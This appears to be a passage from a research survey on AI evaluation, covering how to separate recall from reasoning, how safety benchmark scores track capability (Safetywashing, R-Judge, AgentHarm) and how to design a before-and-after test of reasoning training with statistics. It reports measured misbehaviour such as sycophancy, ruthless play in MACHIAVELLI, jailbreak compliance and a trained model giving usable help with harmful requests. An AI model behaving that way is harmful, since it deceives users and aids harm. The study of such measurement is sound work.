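The gap probably overstates the failure of reasoning. The separate check mentions the danger, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas in the main task the model has to recall it unprompted. Some failures could be failures of recall. The low scores may also reflect disagreement about labels. The correct label on the drug-regimen task is always "contradiction", but an unsafe drug can still lower blood sugar, so a model could reasonably choose another label. With only ten examples per task, one such misunderstanding could affect most of the result.

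### How far the two can be separated

| Design | What stays the same | What varies | Confound it removes | Main confound left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRUX | The facts in the prompt | The model | Unequal recall of those facts | The facts may reveal a plan |
| SynthWorlds | Sentences, links and steps | Names and dates | Answers from memory | Search works worse with invented names |
| IsoSci | The form of the solution | The science | Different solution procedures | Chance gains and imperfect matches |
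| Fast and slow answers | The model and the question | Written reasoning | Differences between models | Thinking also recovers facts |
| Internal activity | The model | The benchmark | Differences between models | Difficulty and hand-assigned labels |
| Classifier labels | The model | The kind of question | Mixing both kinds in one average | The reasoning needed depends on the model |
| Separate fact checks | The model and the fact | Whether the model must apply the fact | Facts the model doesn't know | Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it |

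Even a perfect test could not always divide a gain between recalling facts and reasoning with them. Suppose a model recalls the necessary facts for 60% of questions and uses them correctly 80% of the time, so that it scores 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Training raises recall to 75% and correct use to 90%, which raises the score to 67.5%. Better recall alone would have added 12 points, and better use alone would have added 6. The remaining 1.5 points appear only when both improve, so they cannot be credited to either one alone.

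The answer can also depend on how the researcher treats guessing. In the KRUX results, we can take the score with R1's facts as a measure of how well a model uses facts, and divide the score without them by it to estimate recall. This gives 75% for Qwen before mathematics training and 74% after it, and 65% and 67% for Llama. On these figures, training hardly changed recall. But GPQA has four options, and if we first remove the points expected from guessing, the estimates become 46% and 51% for Qwen, and 17% and 39% for Llama. Now recall has improved in both models and more than doubled in one. (Llama's original score was only 3 points above guessing, so its estimate is especially shaky.)

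Reasoning and knowledge also can't be fully separated in general, because a model has to work out which facts a problem needs before it can recall them. It also sometimes recalls a fact only after writing down related ones, as Gemini-2.5-Flash did when it listed the kings of Nepal. For a particular set of facts, though, researchers can find out whether a model stores them, whether it produces them unprompted and whether it uses them correctly once it has them.

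## Separating safety from capability, and testing all three together

Safety scores have the same problem as science scores, because a model can do better on a safety test just by becoming more capable. A model that gets better at interpreting questions will answer more trick questions correctly in a truthfulness test, even if nobody trained it to be truthful. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety scores follow capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

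### A capability score for every model

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across models. It captured 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value as its capability score.

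They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, with the safety tests scored so that higher means safer. Spearman's correlation between two rankings is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low.

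| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising expert-level answers | GPQA | 0.78 |
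| Resistance to altered or tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lack of weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests in the study closely followed capability, but their names don't reliably show which ones. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong, and capable models do well on it. Capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures how ruthlessly a model plays text adventures, and on Sycophancy, which measures how often it repeats the answer the user prefers. In one version of BBQ, the text doesn't say which person a question is about, so a biased model falls back on a stereotype. In the other, the text supplies the answer, so the test measures reading comprehension, and its scores had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Developers have reported results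 from this second version as safety results.

GPQA is on the list because it was also designed for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. A laboratory could therefore report the same GPQA gain as progress in science, reasoning or safety.

Measured calibration depends on the formula used. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a better score of 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. Reasoning training usually changes accuracy, so a better Brier score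 after training doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

### What a correlated test is still good for

However, a test can correlate with capability and still measure something that matters. A model that repeats a dangerous medical misconception puts the user at risk, even if a smarter model would have avoided it. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.81² = 0.34), so two equally capable models can differ a good deal in truthfulness.

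Ren, Basart and colleagues would accept much of this. They argue that if truthfulness improves whenever developers build a bigger model, safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse. They also say that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. A test with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

How much the correlation matters therefore depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing a model to give medical information needs to know how often it is wrong, whatever the reason. Someone who claims that a new method makes models safer has to show a larger gain than capability alone would bring. Testing the same model before and after applying the method is usually enough if the method doesn't change capability. Reasoning training does change it, so this comparison mixes safety gains with capability gains unless researchers also measure capability separately.

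### From test scores to harm

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found problems that would remain even if none of the benchmarks' scores correlated with capability. They judged that 81% test only predefined risks and 68% use isolated single exchanges. Pass rates are the main or only result in 79%, so an insult can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

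They suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, taking the shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
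|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The paper's own results for the last two rows are equivalent to about 1,150 and 120. The paper seems to have multiplied each refusal rate by the other category's share.) The exposures differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates look broadly similar. The calculation assumes that ordinary requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, but the test prompts are often harder.

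Weighting by exposure helps a company decide what to fix first, but it can hide what training did to a model. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the benchmark's standard for a good response 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet the researchers estimated that the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times as great, largely because more teenagers use ChatGPT. A comparison of a model before and after training should keep the mix and number of requests fixed.

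### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full *Safetywashing* analysis on reasoning models. In the closest study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Only a few of the 22 were reasoning models.

In R-Judge, one of the four, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

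The link with capability also depended on how the researchers scored the same answers. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks, also disappeared with more models, as the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5.

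An agent can appear safe on AgentHarm because it lacks ability. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, had the best AgentHarm score, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to failing at harmful tasks it attempted.

Another result suggests that some safety tests measure something other than capability. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, the researchers found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence that they agree on that one behaviour, but weak evidence about safety in general.

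Safety comparisons between reasoning models and other models give mixed results. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports a safety score of 0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.52 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but warns against generalising from one pair. In *DeepSight* (2026), reasoning models averaged 11.6% on a manipulation test where higher scores are safer, compared with about 30% for other models. On the same study's deception test, R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for first at 96.7%, while a smaller Qwen reasoning model scored 58.9%.

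### Why correlations across models can't show what training did

A correlation describes how models differ from one another. Training could make every model less safe without disturbing it. Here are three invented models, each tested before and after the same training:

| | Capability before | Safety before | Capability after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
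| Model C | 60 | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The correlation between capability and safety is 1 both before and after training. Pooling all six results gives 0.68. Yet training lowered each model's safety score by five points.

This can happen when something else raises both scores across models. For instance, a developer with a large budget can afford more pretraining and more safety training, so its models may be more capable and safer even if neither property improves the other. Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with similar MMLU and GPQA scores differed in safety between developers, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

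Something similar to the invented case happened when Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematics solutions. The model got better at science but complied with far more harmful requests, a result no one could have predicted from the *Safetywashing* table.

### Whether reasoning and knowledge appear as separate factors

If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, one might expect test scores to fall into two groups. Researchers can look for such groups with factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of underlying quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test depends on that factor.

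Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Knowledge did not form a separate factor. WikiFact, a test of factual recall, grouped with comprehension, and TruthfulQA grouped with reasoning. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, as expected with barely more language models than tasks.

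A much larger sample didn't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning either. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests, expecting separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. That factor structure failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. The version that worked had one general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation, and a weaker one shared by the knowledge and reading tests, but reasoning had no variation separate from general ability.

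*Sloth* (2024), by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, includes factors called "reasoning", "knowledge" and "instruction following". The researchers chose these labels by interpreting the loadings subjectively. Their "knowledge" factor is based on three tests of school science and common sense, while MMLU and GPQA, which demand far more facts, load on "reasoning". Such labels are also uncertain because rotating the factors gives different combinations that fit the scores equally well.

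These three studies mostly predate reasoning models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores on 133 benchmarks for 84 recent models, most of which reason before answering. More than three quarters of the possible scores were missing. Two factors were enough to predict hidden scores about as well as possible. The first was general capability, and every benchmark loaded on it in the same direction. The second had long-context and coding tests at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other, so it doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models.

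The best hint of a split comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer describes the second factor as contrasting depth of search with breadth of recall, which is close to the distinction between reasoning and knowledge. However, the later group contains only four models.

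Krakauer also removed the general factor from five tests and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The calculation nearly guarantees this result. If five tests depend equally on a general factor, the scores left for each model after removing it must sum to about zero, which makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remains between MATH and GPQA is more interesting, though it is based on only 19 models.

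Factor analysis can only separate abilities that vary separately across the models in the sample. Bigger models trained on more text tend to know more and reason better, so knowledge and reasoning rise together even if they work differently inside the model. Some evidence suggests that size affects them unequally. On one public leaderboard, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that small models had caught up less on MMLU-Pro and GPQA than on hard mathematics. Even if a single factor dominated, a training step could still improve reasoning without changing knowledge. Finding such a step requires an experiment on one model.

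### A test plan for one model

The experiment compares copies of the model saved just before and just after reasoning training. Both copies answer the same science questions twice, once as written and once with the necessary facts in the prompt. A person should take the facts from reference works, shuffle them and mix in some irrelevant ones, so that the list doesn't reveal how to solve the problem. Short written answers are better than multiple choice because they are harder to guess.

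Thinking must be in the same state for both copies. Running everything with thinking on and again with thinking off makes eight runs in all. These invented results are for thinking on:

| Invented scores | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts not supplied | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Facts supplied | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Benefit of supplying facts | 20 points | 10 points | |

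When both copies are given the facts, the trained one scores 5 points higher, so it has become better at using facts. Without the facts, it scores 15 points higher. The other 10 points come from better access, meaning the model now produces needed facts that it used to lack. The last row shows the same 10 points as a drop in how much supplying the facts helps.

Better access could come from better recall or from new facts that training put into the weights. Researchers can distinguish the two with an encoding test like WikiProfile's. If both copies complete 80% of the facts the questions need, training probably improved recall. If completion rises from 80% to 90%, at least some of the gain may come from new facts, which is quite possible after SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Researchers can also look only at questions whose facts the model had encoded before training, since a gain in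 access on those can't come from new facts.

A safety test needs to pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words. For example, a request for help poisoning someone with polonium could be paired with a question about how doctors detect polonium poisoning. The test also needs three possible outcomes for the harmful requests, because of the problem with AgentHarm. The figures below are also invented.

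| 200 pairs of requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refused | 160 | 160 |
| Harmful: tried to help but failed | 20 | 4 |
| Harmful: gave usable help | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless: refused | 20 | 20 |

This model is as willing to help with harmful requests as before, and its over-refusal rate is unchanged. But it now gives usable help in 18% of harmful cases instead of 10%, because it is better at the tasks it attempts. Counting only refusals would miss this added danger, while counting only usable help would make it look as if training had weakened the refusals.

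Evaluators can also ask both copies, separately, whether each request is harmful. If the trained copy labels a request as harmful and then complies anyway, it can still recognise the danger.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The split into 5 and 10 points assumes the two effects add together. If they multiply instead, as in the earlier example of recall and correct use, the same scores give 3.3 points for use, 10.8 for access and 0.9 that belongs to neither alone. The conclusion is similar here, but the leftover part can be substantial when the changes are larger.

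Ceilings on scores are a harder problem. Suppose 30% of the questions are flawed or far too hard, so no version of the model can score above 70%. Training raises the score from 40% to 55% without the facts, and from 60% to 65% with them. It halves the distance to the ceiling both times, so the 10-point difference between the gains, which was credited to better access, may only mean that the model had less room to improve when it already had the facts. Researchers could test experts with the same list of facts to see how high a score is possible, and then drop the flawed questions.

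### How many questions the plan needs

If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score near 50%, that is 3.5 points with 200 questions and 1.1 points with 2,000. The error of a difference is larger, because both scores contribute to it, and "better access" is a difference between two differences. Treating the four runs as independent gives these standard errors for the invented results:

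| | Estimate | Standard error, 200 questions | Standard error, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without supplied facts | 15 points | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Better use of facts | 5 points | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Better access to facts | 10 points | 6.9 | 2.2 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 200 questions, the interval for better access runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the experiment could not show that access had improved. With 2,000 questions, the interval is about 6 to 14 points. GPQA-Diamond, with its 198 questions, is too small for this plan unless the effects are very large.

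The runs are not really independent, since both copies answer the same questions, and this usually helps. If a share b of the questions go from wrong to right and a share c go from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the 5-point gain with supplied facts comes from 10% of questions improving and 5% getting worse. Its standard error is then 2.7 points with 200 questions and 0.9 with 2,000, a little over half the figures in the table. Researchers can calculate this only if they have the result for every question.

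Measuring rare failures also takes large tests. A model that complies with none of 200 harmful requests could still have a true attack success rate as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If it complies with none of 2,000, that upper limit falls to about 0.15%.

Adding more questions can't correct for a change in the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which repeated runs with the same prompts differed by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software moved scores by more than 5 points. That is as large as the whole "better use" effect in the example. Training also varies from run to run, so a claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, needs several training runs with different random seeds.

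### What to publish

Yu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to fix and record model versions, settings, prompts and graders. Ren, Basart and colleagues want every new safety test to come with its correlation with capability. For a before-and-after study of reasoning training, a useful report would include:

- the exact copies of the model before and after training, along with the training data, the reward and the number of training runs
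- every prompt word for word, including system prompts, example answers and supplied facts
- the thinking setting, the sampling settings and the number of answers per question
- the token limit, and how many responses reached it
- separate counts of wrong answers, abstentions, safety refusals and responses the grader could not read
- the grader's version and instructions, and how often it agreed with people
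- both safety error rates, with failed harmful attempts counted apart from refusals
- standard errors, with an account of which sources of variation they cover
- the result for every question in every run, so that others can count gains and losses and regrade the answers (for harmful requests, an identifier and the outcome can stand in for the text)
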